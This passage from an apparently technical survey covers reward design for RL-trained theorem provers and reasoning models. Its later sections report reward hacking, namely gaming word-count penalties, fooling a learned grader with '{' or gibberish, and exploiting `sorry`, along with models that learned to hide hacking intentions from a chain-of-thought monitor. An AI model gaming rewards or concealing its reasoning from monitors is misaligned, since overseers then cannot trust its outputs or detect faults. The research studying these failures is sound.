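A proof assistant can also identify where a failed proof went wrong. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Minsu Kim and Se-Young Yun of KAIST used this information to score individual tactics. Every tactic in an accepted proof scores 1. In a rejected proof, tactics before the first error score −0.05, and the faulty tactic and everything after it score −0.1. Later tactics count as faulty even if Lean reports no error in them, because they build on an invalid step.

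The method subtracts from each score the share of the group's proofs that Lean accepted. It then adds the result to the usual GRPO advantage, but only at the first token of each tactic, which is normally the tactic's name. If Lean accepts one proof out of four, the advantages are as follows:

| Where the tactic occurs | GRPO advantage, every token | Extra advantage, first token only |
|---|---|---|
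| In the accepted proof | +1.73 | +0.75 |
| In a rejected proof, before the error | −0.58 | −0.30 |
| In a rejected proof, from the error onwards | −0.58 | −0.35 |

Unlike a style preference, the term never favours one correct proof over another for being shorter or tidier, because every tactic in an accepted proof gets the same score. When all four proofs are correct, the extra advantage is zero. The more detailed scoring applies only to rejected proofs, which would receive no reward from a gated style bonus.

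The design also avoids two problems that affected other secondary terms. A rejected proof never earns a positive score, so the model can't gain by writing many sound steps that don't complete the proof, as it might with ordinary partial credit. And because the method doesn't divide the tactic scores by their standard deviation, they stay small when every proof fails. The extra advantages are then −0.05 for sound steps and −0.1 for the rest, so the update discourages every step the model tried, but discourages the sound ones slightly less.

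### How much did the tactic scores help?

Kim and Yun trained two 7-billion-parameter provers on 10,000 theorems, with four attempts per theorem. The table shows the share of problems that one of them, STP-Lean, solved in 64 attempts. ProofNet's test set has 186 university-level theorems.

| Training | miniF2F | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 19.1% |
| Outcome only (GRPO) | 57.9% | 19.0% |
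| Tactic scores only | 56.8% | 17.9% |
| Outcome and tactic scores | 59.2% | 19.0% |
| Same, with −0.1 for every tactic in a rejected proof | 58.7% | 18.1% |
| Same, without marking later tactics as faulty | 58.2% | 18.3% |
| Same, without subtracting the group's success rate | 57.4% | 18.3% |
| Same, with the extra advantage on every token of a tactic | 57.8% | 18.1% |

The combination scored highest on miniF2F, beating outcome-only training by 1.3 percentage points, or about three problems. On ProofNet, no form of training beat the original model at 64 attempts. With 32 attempts, the combination led outcome-only training by 1.4 points on miniF2F and 1.2 on ProofNet. For the other prover, based on DeepSeek's, it led by 0.4 to 1.0 points in all four comparisons. Most of these gaps are about as large as the standard deviations of the scores, but nearly all of them favor the combination, and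 that consistency is better evidence than any single gap.

Training with tactic scores alone barely improved the model's results on miniF2F and made them slightly worse on ProofNet. Kim and Yun conclude that the outcome reward gives the model its overall goal and the tactic scores help it assign credit to intermediate steps.

It is less clear that the benefit comes from locating the error. In the example with one accepted proof out of four, a sound step and a faulty step in a rejected proof differ by only 0.05, while tactics in accepted and rejected proofs differ by more than 1. The term therefore mostly reflects whether the whole proof was accepted, with extra weight on the choice of each tactic. When every tactic in a rejected proof got the same score, which removes information about where the error was, the model still solved 58.7% of miniF2F. With 32 attempts, this version did slightly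 better than the full method, at 57.7% against 57.1%. It did worse than the full method on ProofNet, so locating the error may help there.

The placement of the extra advantage seems to matter at least as much. Moving it from the first token of each tactic to the last, or spreading it over all of them, lowered the miniF2F score at 64 attempts by 1.4 to 1.7 points. The first token determines whether the model will, for example, introduce an intermediate claim or call an automated tactic, so concentrating the advantage there makes sense.

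### Sound steps that lead nowhere

Lean can check whether a step is valid, but not whether it is useful. Kim and Yun give an example from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad, where the problem is to find every function f on the integers that satisfies f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b)). The trained model wrote out the equation for nine specific pairs of numbers, simplified the results, and called `omega`, a tactic for linear arithmetic on integers. `omega` failed because it can't handle an unknown function. The method penalized the `omega` call more than the nine pointless equations because the equations were valid.

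Every step in an accepted proof scores 1, even a pointless one, so the method could encourage padding. The average length of the model's proofs stayed about the same under all the rewards, which suggests that it didn't, although the accepted proofs could still contain some extra padding that doesn't show up in the average.

The time limit on Lean may have influenced proof style more than the tactic scores did. Any proof that took longer than 15 seconds to check counted as a failure. When the researchers compared limits of 5, 10, 15 and 30 seconds, the 5-second limit did worst because it rejected too many valid proofs, but 10 and 15 seconds sometimes gave better results than 30. Kim and Yun suggest that the tighter limits favoured short, standard proofs, which were also less likely to contain errors. If so, the time limit encouraged efficient proofs without any secondary term.

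Kim and Yun show how to write the tactic scores of any single proof as changes in a potential, but that potential depends on the proof. The same theorem would need a potential of −5 for an accepted proof with five tactics and −10 for one with ten, while potential-based shaping requires a single value for both. Kim and Yun claim no formal guarantee from shaping theory.

### Charging for every tactic

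AlphaProof receives a reward of −1 for each tactic until the proof is complete, so it can't do well by failing quickly. A proof of 12 tactics receives −12, while an attempt that runs to 100 tactics without finishing receives −100.

The cost can still favour a less reliable approach. Suppose one approach always proves a theorem in 30 tactics, and another takes 5 tactics but works only 80% of the time. If the second approach runs to the limit of 100 tactics whenever it fails, its average reward is

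$$0.8 \times (-5) + 0.2 \times (-100) = -24$$

which is better than −30. AlphaProof has some protection against this because it searches through many possible continuations, so one failed approach doesn't have to end the attempt. The cost also treats all tactics alike, whether they take a millisecond or a minute, and so favours tactics that do a lot of work in one step.

AlphaProof, which used this reward, and a geometry system called AlphaGeometry together solved four of six olympiad problems, a score equivalent to a silver medal (Nature Asia, 2025). Because the search, training data and computing power also affected the result, it shows that a penalty for each tactic is compatible with strong performance, but not that the penalty contributed to it.

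### Shortening proofs as a separate task

Gu and colleagues left the prover unchanged and trained a separate model to shorten its accepted proofs, which avoided most of the conflict between correctness and brevity.

They first needed proofs to practise on. A model turned written solutions to mathematics problems into outlines of Lean proofs, with gaps where the details belonged, and each gap became a separate theorem. Removing the theorems that simple automation could prove left 307,000, of which Goedel-Prover-V2 proved 145,000.

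The team trained the shortening model in two ways. In expert iteration, the model writes four new versions of each proof, Lean discards the invalid ones, and the model learns from the shortest if it is at least 20% shorter than the original. The next round starts from the shortened proofs. The second method, reinforcement learning, used the gated reward for the fraction of length saved and started from a model that had completed two rounds of expert iteration. The table shows the average reduction in length after a mechanical clean-up. PutnamBench's problems come from a university competition, and its proofs are much longer.

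| Training | miniF2F, 1 attempt | miniF2F, best of 32 | PutnamBench, 1 attempt | PutnamBench, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert iteration, three rounds | 49.0% | 72.3% | 8.2% | 26.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 63.6% | 70.9% | 14.9% | 21.1% |
| Reinforcement learning on the test proofs themselves | 72.5% | 73.4% | 23.8% | 24.2% |

Reinforcement learning did much better with one attempt but slightly worse with 32, because the model's attempts became too similar. He and colleagues had found the same trade-off when training a prover on correctness alone. The last row doesn't show cheating, since the aim is to shorten those particular proofs and Lean checks every result.

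The largest reductions came from shortening each proof repeatedly. The model wrote 64 versions of a proof, kept the shortest valid one, and started again from that. After six such rounds and two more with 1,024 versions each, the average proof had gone from 334 tokens to 75 on miniF2F and from 1,468 to 811 on PutnamBench. The average reduction per proof was 87.9% on miniF2F and 57.2% on PutnamBench. Total length fell by less, 78% and 45%, because long proofs are harder to shorten. These best-known figures from *ProofOptimizer* come from a model trained by expert iteration on short examples, not with the composite reward. They also relied on about 2,400 attempts per proof and a verifier to check each attempt.

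Most attempts to shorten long proofs failed. In one test, 63% of the shortened miniF2F proofs were valid, but only 27% of the shortened PutnamBench proofs were. A prover that failed this often would leave most theorems unproved, whereas a failed rewrite only wastes computing time. The team also used Goedel-Prover-V2 to repair the invalid attempts. The repairs often succeeded, but most of the repaired proofs were longer than the originals.

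The method also shortened Seed-Prover's proofs of four 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems by 44% to 54%, using about 3,000 GPU-hours per problem. The model rewrote the proofs of the lemmas but kept every lemma's statement, so it could not remove lemmas that the argument didn't need.

### Faster proofs and better training data

Of the 75 PutnamBench proofs, 50 sped up by more than 10%, and 22 of those sped up by more than 50%. Some miniF2F proofs became much slower. One shows that two numbers with greatest common divisor 8 and least common multiple 112 have a sum of at least 72. The original proof tries each possible value of the first number and uses a quick arithmetic check to rule out 69 of the 71 cases before it considers the second number. The shortened proof omits that check and tries every pair. Verification time rose from 4.9 seconds to 74.6.

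A reward for shorter proofs encourages that change. Under Kim and Yun's 15-second limit, the same change would make a correct proof fail. When Gu and colleagues selected for fewer heartbeats instead of shorter length, the average miniF2F proof needed 57% fewer heartbeats and was 81% shorter, compared with 88% shorter when they selected for length. For a library that people check often, it seems worth giving up a few percentage points of length reduction for reliable speed.

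The shortened proofs also made better training material. The team trained two copies of the same model on the same problems, one with the original proofs, which averaged 147 tokens, and one with the shortened proofs, which averaged 85. The copy trained on the shortened proofs did about 2% better on miniF2F. This preliminary result comes from one comparison, but the gain is larger than any of the three quality terms in *Leanabell-Prover-V2* produced. It also suggests that a prover can learn to write short proofs without a reward for brevity, by training on proofs that another model has shortened and Lean has checked.

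## How do models exploit secondary reward terms?

A brevity bonus rewards a model as much for cutting a useful check as for cutting padding of the same length. Whether either counts as reward hacking depends on the designer's aim. Models can exploit terms for length, format and graded quality in different ways, and some designers add further terms just to prevent this.

### Gaming the count

The simplest way to exploit a length term is to write text that the program undercounts. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that MacDermott and colleagues (2025) penalised models for the number of words they wrote, and the models learned to game the penalty by reasoning in Chinese. This probably worked because simple programs count words by splitting text at spaces. Chinese has no spaces between words, so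 a whole sentence can count as one word.

Measures of proof length have similar loopholes. In Lean, a proof can consist of the tactic `exact` followed by a complete proof term of any size, so a prover that earned a bonus for using few tactics could write a one-tactic proof thousands of tokens long. Gu and colleagues avoid this problem by counting tokens.

### Cutting the checks

Reasoning that is shorter by any count can also have lost something useful. *ShorterBetter* (2025) compared a 7-billion-parameter model trained for brevity with the model it started from, using Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview to sort each sentence of their reasoning by function. The share of tokens used for verification and self-correction fell by 14.1%, and the share used for exploring alternatives fell by 3.9%. Because these are shares, the checks shrank by more than the reasoning as a whole. The paper interprets these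 changes as a sign that the model had become more decisive and less prone to detours.

That reading is fair for problems where checking rarely changes the answer, but training on the reward can also lead a model to skip checks where skipping them does harm. Suppose a check lengthens an answer from 800 tokens to 1,000. The reward is the gated c + λcq, with λ = 0.3 and q = 1 − length/2,000.

| Problems | Accuracy without check | Accuracy with check | Reward without check | Reward with check |
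|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 92% | 1.062 | 1.058 |
| Hard | 50% | 60% | 0.59 | 0.69 |

Training on the easy problems teaches the model to skip the check, which lowers its accuracy by two points. If it also skips the check on hard problems, it loses ten points. Because Arora and Zanette compare lengths within each problem, their penalty doesn't fall more heavily on hard problems, but this helps only with problems in the training set.

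### Does brevity make reasoning less informative?

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and people or other programs can read it to find out what influenced the answer. Pressure to be brief could remove that information even if the answers stay correct.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested this by training three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 2,223 competition mathematics problems, separately with each of three methods of controlling output length. ThinkPrune cuts off every output at a fixed limit and scores what is left. L1 puts a target length in the prompt and penalises any difference from it. The third method, from the developers of the Kimi models, compares each output's length with the shortest and longest outputs for the same problem, and never rewards a wrong answer for brevity. The team evaluated the L1 models at targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens,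 so the nine trained models gave 15 cases.

They measured faithfulness by prediction. A second model sees a question and the first model's answer, then guesses how the first model will answer a similar question. It guesses once without the chain of thought, with accuracy a_no, and once with it, with accuracy a_cot. The score is

$$\frac{a_{\text{cot}} - a_{\text{no}}}{1 - a_{\text{no}}}$$

which is the share of the wrong guesses that the reasoning eliminates. If accuracy rises from 60% to 75%, for example, the score is 0.15/0.40, or 37.5%.

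Faithfulness was significantly lower after training in 11 of the 15 cases. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, L1 shortened the reasoning by about 70% and cut the score from 38.4% to about 21%. But the Kimi method shortened the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's reasoning by 65% and raised its score from 29.8% to 33.1%. ThinkPrune shortened reasoning by 42% and 29% in two models without lowering the score.

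Most of the loss in faithfulness came from changes in the model's answers rather than its explanations. Before training, the Olmo model predicted diabetes almost entirely from a patient's glucose level, and its reasoning gave glucose as the deciding factor. After training with the 1,000-token target, it still described glucose as the main risk, but it answered yes for about half of the prediabetic patients and a quarter of those with normal glucose. Its consistency over repeated answers fell from 99.4% to 83.5%, which made its answers harder to predict from its explanations, and its faithfulness score on this task fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

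Across all 15 cases, changes in faithfulness correlated strongly with changes in consistency (0.87) and less with changes in length (0.46). The correlation with consistency is partly built in, because inconsistent answers lower the highest score any explanation could achieve. In 10 of the 15 cases, the reasoning also lost some information directly, becoming 3 to 8 points less useful for prediction where a small change in the question changed the model's answer.

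These comparisons are with the models before training, not with models trained on correctness alone, so some of the inconsistency may come from training on mathematics and testing on medical and financial records, regardless of the reward.

*Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?* (2025) shortened the reasoning of two Qwen models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, without any training. The models still became less consistent and more often left out reasons that had influenced their answers. The shortening involved no reward, so the models can't have learned these behaviors by gaming one. Some of the harm from brevity may come from having less reasoning to work with.

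### Can a monitor still see what influenced the answer?

Lewis-Lim's team also tested monitorability, meaning whether another model can tell from the chain of thought alone that something in the prompt changed the answer. In one test, the prompt revealed what a user wanted to hear. The monitor did nearly as well when the reasoning was up to 70% shorter, with its score falling by at most 0.08. The shortest chains of thought still opened with a summary of the user's views.

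The other test added a misleading sentence to medical questions, such as a claim that most colleagues favour a particular wrong answer. Monitorability usually fell by 0.1 or less, but at the 512-token target it fell by more than 0.2 in all three models, including from 0.87 to 0.62 in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The drop depended on how much shorter the reasoning had become rather than on its final length. One model was less monitorable than another that wrote shorter chains of thought.

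The influence became hidden in two ways. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen model often stopped mentioning the misleading sentence. The monitor judged that the model had ignored the sentence in 40% of the answers that followed it, up from 6%. The 4-billion-parameter model more often cited the sentence as support for its own clinical argument, as in "Colleagues correctly identify osteosarcoma (C) as the adverse effect". Such cases rose from 11% to 37%.

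A test that only searched the reasoning for a mention of the sentence would count the second kind as honest. Studies that define honesty as mentioning an influence can therefore reach different conclusions from studies that require an acknowledgement that the influence decided the answer.

None of the three methods rewards concealment, but dropping the sentence "my colleagues favour D" saves tokens just as dropping a repeated calculation does. The evidence so far suggests that moderate shortening mostly preserves this kind of information but extreme shortening does not, at least in models of this size and in tests with a single planted influence.

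### When longer answers score higher

Some rewards favour longer answers, sometimes unintentionally, and a length penalty can stop models from exploiting this. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) trained a model on general questions with and without such a penalty. Without it, the model's final answers grew rapidly while its reasoning stayed about the same length, which the paper attributes to reward hacking. With the penalty, reasoning and answers grew together, and the answers stayed shorter. The extra text may have been useful, but a model that was solving harder problems would probably also reason at greater length.

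A deliberate length bonus can teach a model to pad its responses. In a small experiment, *Shaping Reasoning Through Rewards*, a bachelor's thesis by Pradipta at the University of Groningen, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,000 GSM8K questions with three different rewards, running each five times. The model reached 48.4% accuracy with a reward for accuracy and format, 22.8% with added terms for length and repetition, and 29.9% with a further term for visible reasoning steps. Three of the five runs with the second reward collapsed, and the model learned to earn the length bonus with wordy responses that contained nothing useful.

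The thesis describes the length term as a penalty on overly short wrong answers, but the printed formula rewards length in every answer up to 500 tokens. After weighting, a correct answer gains up to 0.10 by getting longer and a wrong one gains up to 0.08. If accuracy were 22.8% on every question, all six attempts in a group would fail about 21% of the time. In those groups, GRPO's division by the standard deviation scales up small differences in the length bonus into a full-sized training signal. The repetition term was supposed to prevent filler, but it measures only the share of three-word sequences that are unique, so filler that never repeats itself gets full marks.

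Pradipta concludes that simpler rewards are better, but the thesis is at most weak evidence about how many terms a reward should have. The experiment changed several terms and weights at once, so one badly designed term could explain most of the result. The figures also conflict. Responses with markers such as "Step 1" were reportedly about 50% accurate under every reward, and nearly all responses under the most complex reward contained these markers, yet overall accuracy under that reward was 29.9%.

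Its length and repetition terms came from *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, where a similar pair instead stabilised the growth of the reasoning and encouraged useful habits such as backtracking. Pairing the two terms is therefore not enough to cause the failure.

### Format and style

A model can easily satisfy a format term without doing what the format is for. Pradipta's most complex reward gave full marks for three step markers, and markers appeared in nearly 100% of responses under it, up from 64.9% under the simple reward. Writing "First" and "Next" is much easier than breaking a problem into useful steps. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls this feature-level exploitation, in which a model produces more of a surface trait that tends to accompany good work because the trait is easier to produce than the work.

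A style term is safer when the program measures almost exactly what the designer wants. The reasoning model in *Magistral* (2025) mixed English, Chinese and Russian words when it trained without a language constraint. The developers translated 10% of their English problems into six other languages and added a reward for reasoning in the user's language. The model then rarely switched languages, and its reasoning performance held up. It could also reason in languages outside those six.

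A program can recognise French with few mistakes, and the easiest way to pass its check is to write French. However, a model can add step markers without reasoning more clearly. Magistral's developers also wanted the language itself, whereas a designer who rewards step markers presumably wants the thinking that usually goes with them. DeepSeek's tags fall between these cases because they help a program extract the answer but are no evidence of good reasoning.

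### Fooling a learned grader

Designers sometimes use another language model as a grader, either because no program can judge the quality they want or because the available programs are too strict. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *From Accuracy to Robustness* that programs that compare an answer with the known result rejected about 14% of correct answers on average, though more than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct. These programs can reject a correct answer because it takes a different form, such as "180 minutes" instead of "3 hours".

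The team therefore sent every answer the program rejected to a model for a second check, and used the combined verdicts to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Its average accuracy on six benchmarks reached 57.3% when an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter model did the second check, compared with 55.0% when the program was the only checker.

Then they fine-tuned the second checker on labelled examples. On answers that the program had rejected, the checker's precision (the share of accepted answers that were correct) rose from 68% to 73%, and the share of correct answers it recognised rose from 49% to 62%. Training with this more accurate checker looked normal for about 450 iterations. Then the reward jumped, while GPT-4o, used as an independent judge, rated fewer and fewer answers correct. The model had learned to answer with a single character such as "{" or with long strings of meaningless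 text, and the checker accepted both. Benchmark accuracy collapsed, and even the run's best checkpoint scored only 55.6%.

Huang and colleagues tested several checkers with 13 kinds of bogus answer to 471 problems. The fine-tuned checker accepted empty symbols such as "{" 29.5% of the time. If that rate applied equally to every problem, writing "{" would earn more reward on average than an honest attempt at any problem the model solves less than 29.5% of the time.

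A brevity bonus would make this worse, even if it applied only to accepted answers, because the model has learned to get answers accepted without solving the problem. With λ = 0.5, a single character gets almost the full bonus and averages a reward of 0.295 × 1.5, or about 0.44. A genuine but long solution with a brevity score of 0.2 earns 1.1 when it succeeds, so the single character earns more on average whenever the long solution would succeed less than 40% of the time.

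### Which graders held up?

How easily a grader was fooled in these tests did not predict whether the model would exploit it. Before fine-tuning, the small checker accepted 23.6% of empty symbols and 20.8% of meaningless text, yet the model trained with it never exploited either. Fine-tuning cut the checker's acceptance of meaningless text to 10.6%, but meaningless text then became one of the model's two main hacks. Huang and colleagues suspect that their model wasn't strong enough to find the original checker's weaknesses. Chance may also have contributed, since training can't reinforce a hack that the model never samples. In either case, one training run without exploitation is weak evidence that a grader is safe.

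The most robust checkers were two versions of xVerify, which give a verdict without first writing out their reasoning. The 3-billion-parameter version accepted at most 1.1% of each of the six main kinds of bogus answer. When the team trained a model with it, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's judgement and training didn't collapse. One explanation is that a bogus answer can mislead a checker while it writes out its reasoning, a step xVerify skips. Size doesn't explain the difference, because the 0.5-billion-parameter version was just as robust and is smaller than the checker that failed.

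Larger checkers usually, but not always, accepted fewer bogus answers. At 72 billion parameters, the general version of Qwen2.5 accepted 1.2% of them on average, and the mathematical version accepted 12.0%.

### Why a quality score is easier to fool than a proof checker

Lean accepts a theorem only if it has been proved, unless Lean's kernel has a bug. A learned grader estimates a score from patterns in its training examples, so it can be badly wrong on strange outputs even when it is accurate on ordinary ones. Training then reinforces the strange outputs that score well, which leads to the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured.

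Huang and colleagues' checker had a fairly easy task, because it was given the correct answer and only had to check whether the model's answer matched. A grader of elegance or readability has no correct answer to compare against. Hacking such a grader would also be harder to notice. GPT-4o could classify "{" as a non-solution, but if a readability score goes up, a designer may have no independent way to tell whether the proofs are easier to read.

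Wang and colleagues attribute reward hacking to compression. A complicated aim is reduced to one number, many different outputs get the same number, and training favours those that are easiest to produce. They say a valid proof and a fabricated argument can receive the same score. This is true when a program checks only the final answer, but not when Lean checks the proof.

Counting a learned quality score only when Lean accepts the proof therefore limits what a model can gain by fooling the grader. Accepted proofs may be unreadable, but they are still valid. The earlier bound on lost accuracy holds even if the quality scores are meaningless, as long as they lie between 0 and 1. However, it applies to the best policy, not to individual training steps.

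### Penalise a hack or discard it?

If a monitor can recognise some hacks, a designer can subtract a penalty from the rewards of flagged outputs or leave those outputs out of the update. These choices have different effects under GRPO. Suppose a group of six programs contains one correct program, two hacks that pass the tests without solving the problem, and three failures. The monitor catches one of the hacks.

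| Treatment of the flagged hack | Correct program | Missed hack | Flagged hack | Each failure | Both hacks added up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep its reward of 1 | +1.00 | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +2.00 |
| Discard it | +1.22 | +1.22 | none | −0.82 | +1.22 |
| Reduce its reward to 0 | +1.41 | +1.41 | −0.71 | −0.71 | +0.71 |
| Reduce its reward to −1 | +1.21 | +1.21 | −1.70 | −0.24 | −0.49 |

Discarding the flagged hack means the update no longer reinforces it, but the update then reinforces the missed hack more strongly. Cancelling the flagged hack's reward works better because the hack then counts as a failure, but the update still encourages hacking overall. Only the larger penalty makes the update discourage hacking overall. This assumes that the two hacks are similar enough that discouraging one also discourages the other.

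More generally, if the monitor catches a share m of the hacks and each flagged output loses P, a hack earns 1 − mP on average. To make hacking no better than failing, the penalty must be at least

$$P \ge \frac{1}{m}$$

which is about 1.1 for a monitor that catches 90% of hacks and 2 for one that catches half. But a monitor also makes mistakes about honest work. If it wrongly flags 10% of correct programs, a penalty of 2 lowers their average reward from 1 to 0.8. A poor monitor therefore needs a larger penalty, which also does more damage to correct work. Discarding is gentler on honest outputs, because a wrongly flagged program costs the model one useful example and no more.

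With either treatment, a hack that escapes the monitor keeps its full reward, so the model can also learn to avoid detection. Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite an experiment in which Baker and colleagues (2025) penalised signs of hacking in the chain of thought, and the models learned to hide their intentions and kept hacking. If the monitor's judgement becomes part of the reward, the model can exploit it too, and the designer loses an independent way to check for hacks.

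### A binary reward can be hacked too

Removing every secondary term doesn't prevent reward hacking if the verifier accepts wrong outputs. Lean itself is very reliable, but the program that runs it may not be. A Lean proof can contain the placeholder `sorry` in place of a missing argument, and Lean reports this as a warning instead of an error. A verifier that checked only for errors would accept `sorry` as a proof of any theorem.

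*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) gives an example from Helff and colleagues (2026) in which a model has to work out a general rule from labelled examples. The verifier checks only whether the response labels those examples correctly, so trained models often skip the rule and list the labels.

Such a verifier's reward is a composite reward, c + h, where c is 1 for a correct output and h is 1 for a hack, a wrong output that the verifier accepts. The inner-product test from earlier then applies with λ = 1. The designer of an ordinary composite reward could reduce λ, but here it is fixed because the verifier can't distinguish hacks from correct outputs.

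Moya and colleagues describe the same contest with two quantities, the share p of outputs that the verifier accepts and the share q of accepted outputs that are hacks. Accuracy is p(1 − q), and with a dot for the rate of change over time, it changes at the rate

$$(1-q)\,\dot p \;-\; p\,\dot q$$

The first part is the accuracy gained because the verifier accepts more outputs, and the second is the accuracy lost because more of the accepted outputs are hacks. The reward depends only on p, so it can keep rising while accuracy falls.

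The softmax model with one logit per output shows how this can happen. Suppose a model gives a correct answer 10% of the time, a hack 50% and a rejected answer 40%. A small update makes both the correct answer and the hack more likely, but it raises the hack's probability more. If hacks have reached 70% and rejected answers have fallen to 20%, the next update makes the correct answer less likely, because the hack's probability rises by more than the rejected answer's falls.

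This growth can feed itself. Write s_G, s_H and s_N for the directions in which the parameters must move to raise the log-probability of correct, hacked and rejected outputs. Moya and colleagues prove that the share of hacks grows exactly when

$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) \;+\; q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 \;>\; 0$$

The first term is positive when learning to prefer correct outputs to rejected ones also favours hacks over correct outputs. For example, if correct outputs and hacks share a style that rejected outputs lack, learning that style may help the hacks more. The second term is never negative and grows with q, so hacks that are already common tend to become more common. In simulations where hacks initially made up 10% of accepted outputs, accuracy improved throughout. When they started at 30%, accuracy rose and then fell, and when they started at 50%, it fell from the beginning.

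They also tested a language model with 0.5 billion parameters. The model had to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint in which only the last two digits were right, so the model could pass the check by copying the hint instead of solving the task. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the outputs on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

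The researchers set up this failure on purpose. They first trained the model on as many hacks as correct answers, and the hint made hacking easy. The experiment shows how far reward and accuracy can diverge, but not how often they do in practice.

### What the training record can't reveal

Moya and colleagues also prove that no monitor can detect accepted errors from the training record alone, even if the record includes every output, verdict and gradient. If the verifier gives the same verdicts, training runs identically and leaves the same record whether all accepted outputs are correct or some are wrong. By the same argument, no correction based only on that record can guarantee fewer hacks without also risking correct answers.

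Any outside knowledge of correctness can help distinguish hacks from correct answers when the verdicts can't. For example, someone who reads a few accepted outputs and finds "{" has learned something that the verdicts don't contain. The researchers call such a check an audit and use audits to correct the update. The correction lowers the probability of the hacks that the audits found, after removing the part of that change that would affect how quickly acceptance rises. To a first approximation, any probability that the correction removes from hacks then goes to correct answers.

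In the digit task, this raised accuracy on test prompts to 97.2% when the method audited every accepted output, and to 95.2% when it audited a quarter of them. The theory assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct answer, but the answer-matching programs that Huang and colleagues tested sometimes did. It also assumes that audits are accurate. A program can audit digit sequences perfectly, but auditing a readability grade requires people to judge whether a proof is easy to follow, and they may disagree.

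## Which reward designs keep correctness first?

GRPO adds up the terms of a composite reward and then normalises the total, so outputs that succeeded in different ways can get the same advantage. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) instead normalises each reward separately and then adds the results. In the paper's experiments, this usually improved both accuracy and brevity, but it doesn't put correctness first. In most experiments so far, gating the other rewards on correctness has done that more reliably than normalising them separately or giving them a smaller weight, though the outputs are usually somewhat longer.

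### Normalising before adding

Suppose a model writes two outputs for a prompt, and each can earn 1 point for correctness and 1 for brevity.

| First output | Second output | Total rewards | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, long | Correct, long | 0 and 1 | −1 and +1 | −1 and +1 |
| Wrong, long | Correct, short | 0 and 2 | −1 and +1 | −2 and +2 |
| Correct, long | Correct, short | 1 and 2 | −1 and +1 | −1 and +1 |
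| Wrong, short | Correct, long | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

GRPO's advantages are the same in the first three rows because, with two outputs, they depend only on which total is higher. GDPO gives a stronger signal when one output earns both rewards and the other earns neither. In the last row, neither method gives the correct answer a higher advantage than the short one.

With a weight w_k for each reward k, GDPO's advantage for output i is

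$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{ik}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

where μ_k and σ_k are the mean and standard deviation of that reward within the group. GDPO then normalises these sums over the whole batch. Since that last step rescales every group equally, a small weight stays small even when all the outputs in a group are correct. This removes the cancellation that lets GRPO turn a weight of 0.01 into a full-sized length signal.

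GDPO recovers less information than Liu and colleagues suggest. In one of their examples, three outputs earn (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other, so every total is 1 and GRPO's advantages are zero. GDPO's advantages are also zero, although Liu and colleagues say they are not, because the second reward is exactly 1 minus the first and the normalised values cancel. When every output in a group has the same total, GDPO with equal weights can distinguish between outputs only if there are at least three binary rewards.

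Separate normalisation can also let a rare fault outweigh correctness. Suppose 8 of 16 outputs are correct, and one of the correct outputs is the only one to exceed the length limit. With equal weights, that output gets +1 for correctness and −3.87 for length before the batch step. Its total is −2.87, while each wrong answer gets −0.74. The long correct answer ranks below all the wrong ones unless the length weight is under about 0.48. Under ordinary GRPO with equal weights, it would tie with the wrong answers. Gating the length reward fixes the order, giving the long correct answer +0.12 and each wrong one −1.88.

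### The length reward rose first

Liu's team trained three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on 40,000 competition problems for 500 steps. Each output could earn 1 point for a correct answer and 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens.

The 1.5-billion-parameter model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps under both GRPO and GDPO, while its correctness reward dropped. The correctness reward then recovered, more under GDPO than under GRPO. After about 400 steps, it began to fall again under GRPO but kept improving under GDPO. On AIME, the model scored 29.8% before training, 23.1% after GRPO and 29.4% after GDPO.

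The team then tried to put correctness first in the 7-billion-parameter model by lowering the weight of the length reward and by giving that reward only for correct answers. The table shows accuracy on AIME and the share of outputs over 4,000 tokens. Before training, these were 55.4% and 85.6%.

| Length weight | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, gated | GDPO, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50.2% / 2.1% | 53.1% / 0.2% | 53.3% / 29.2% | 57.7% / 12.3% |
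| 0.75 | 51.2% / 2.5% | 54.4% / 1.5% | 55.5% / 38.3% | 56.0% / 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 52.1% / 2.3% | 53.8% / 0.8% | 56.5% / 43.8% | 57.7% / 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 53.3% / 4.9% | 54.7% / 3.9% | 56.8% / 51.2% | 57.7% / 32.8% |

Without a gate, lowering the weight to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often the model exceeded the limit. Accuracy under GRPO rose slightly with each reduction but stayed below the starting level even at 0.25. With the gate, lowering the weight loosened the limit much more predictably.

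### What the gate bought

At a weight of 1, gating raised accuracy by 3.1 points under GRPO and 4.6 under GDPO, partly by relaxing brevity. For GRPO, lowering the weight to 0.25 without gating worked better than gating. It gave the same 53.3% accuracy with only 4.9% of outputs over the limit, compared with 29.2% with gating. Gating looks better with GDPO, where three of the four gated runs beat the best ungated one by 3 points. But every gated run exceeded the limit more often than every ungated run, so the experiment can't show which design is more accurate at equal brevity.

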